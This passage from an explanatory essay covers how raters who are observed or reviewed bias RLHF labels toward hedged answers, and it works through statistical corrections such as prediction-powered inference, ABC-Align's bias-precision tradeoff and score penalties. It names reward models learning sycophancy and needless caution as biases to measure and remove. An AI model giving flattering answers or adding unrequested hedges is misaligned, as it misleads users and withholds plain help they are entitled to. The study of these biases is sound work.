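Here *o* is 1 for a reviewed rater and 0 for a lightly observed one, and *b* is the advantage a review gives the hedged answer. In the example, *d* is 0.41 and *b* is 0.61. The developer estimates *d* and *b* from all 10,000 labels, then sets *o* to 0 when using the scores for training. This uses the data more fully than reweighting does, especially if *b* is similar across many questions. If observation favours hedging in medical answers but brevity in coding answers, a single *b* will be wrong for both.

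Both methods need random assignment, to make the groups comparable, and a record of who worked under which condition. A developer can't count on reconstructing the conditions later. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two answers can't reveal hidden types of rater, however the developer analyses them. The developer also has to measure the size of a bias, not just know that it exists, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues about human biases generally. Estimating how noisy people are doesn't always help. In simulations for *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), this improved the learned rewards for some biases but not for over-optimism.

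A developer can compare observed raters with users by collecting a small sample of users' preferences in routine use, on pairs the raters have also labelled. The developer then measures the average gap between the two groups and uses it to correct the raters' results on the remaining pairs. If 60% of users and 44% of raters choose the blunt answer on the shared pairs, the correction is 16 points, and an overall figure of 45% becomes 61%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) uses a related idea, using tasks where people's real aim is known to learn how their choices are biased.

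The small sample limits how precise the answer can be. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the correction removes all the bias, adding cheap labels (here, the observed raters') can't reduce the error below a floor set by the number of trusted labels (here, the users'). The cheap labels help only as far as they predict the trusted ones. If a rater and a user agree about as often as OpenAI's contractors did, 73% of the time, their choices correlate at roughly 0.46. Even unlimited observed labels would then reduce the standard error of the overall share by only about 11%, compared with using the users' labels alone.

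Frankel and colleagues therefore accept a little bias in return for more precision. When cheap labels are plentiful, the best share of the bias to remove is

*a* = *B*² / (*B*² + *S* / *n*)

where *B* is the bias, *n* is the number of trusted labels and *S* is the variation in them that the cheap labels can't predict. The method sets this for each step of training, but the same algebra works for a simple percentage. With 1,000 users' labels and *S* = 0.19, the developer should remove about 99% of a 15-point bias but only about 35% of a 1-point bias, because trying to remove the rest would add more error than it took away. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods achieved, but their cheap labels came from AI judges, not from people under observation.

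A developer who can't collect such a sample might subtract a penalty from the score of every hedged answer, similar to the one Shapira and colleagues derive for sycophancy. In the mole example, subtracting 0.61 from the hedged answer's score would restore the users' ranking, but the same penalty might also lower the score of a warning that a patient needed. This approach also requires a reliable way to detect unnecessary hedging. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that length and formatting biases are easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy, and needless caution is probably harder to detect than length. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes how to find individual labels that led a reward model to favour long or sycophantic answers, using small sets of examples chosen to expose each bias. A similar set might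 find labels that reward needless hedging, but someone would have to decide which hedges were needless.

Collecting a routine-use sample seems the best of these options for learning what users prefer, because the other corrections still need some evidence of those preferences. But the sample can also be biased. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a request also judges the answers, since people who hold a mistaken belief will favour answers that agree with it. For medical questions, the sample should therefore include a doctor's judgments, and the developer has to decide how much weight to give them when the doctor and patient disagree.
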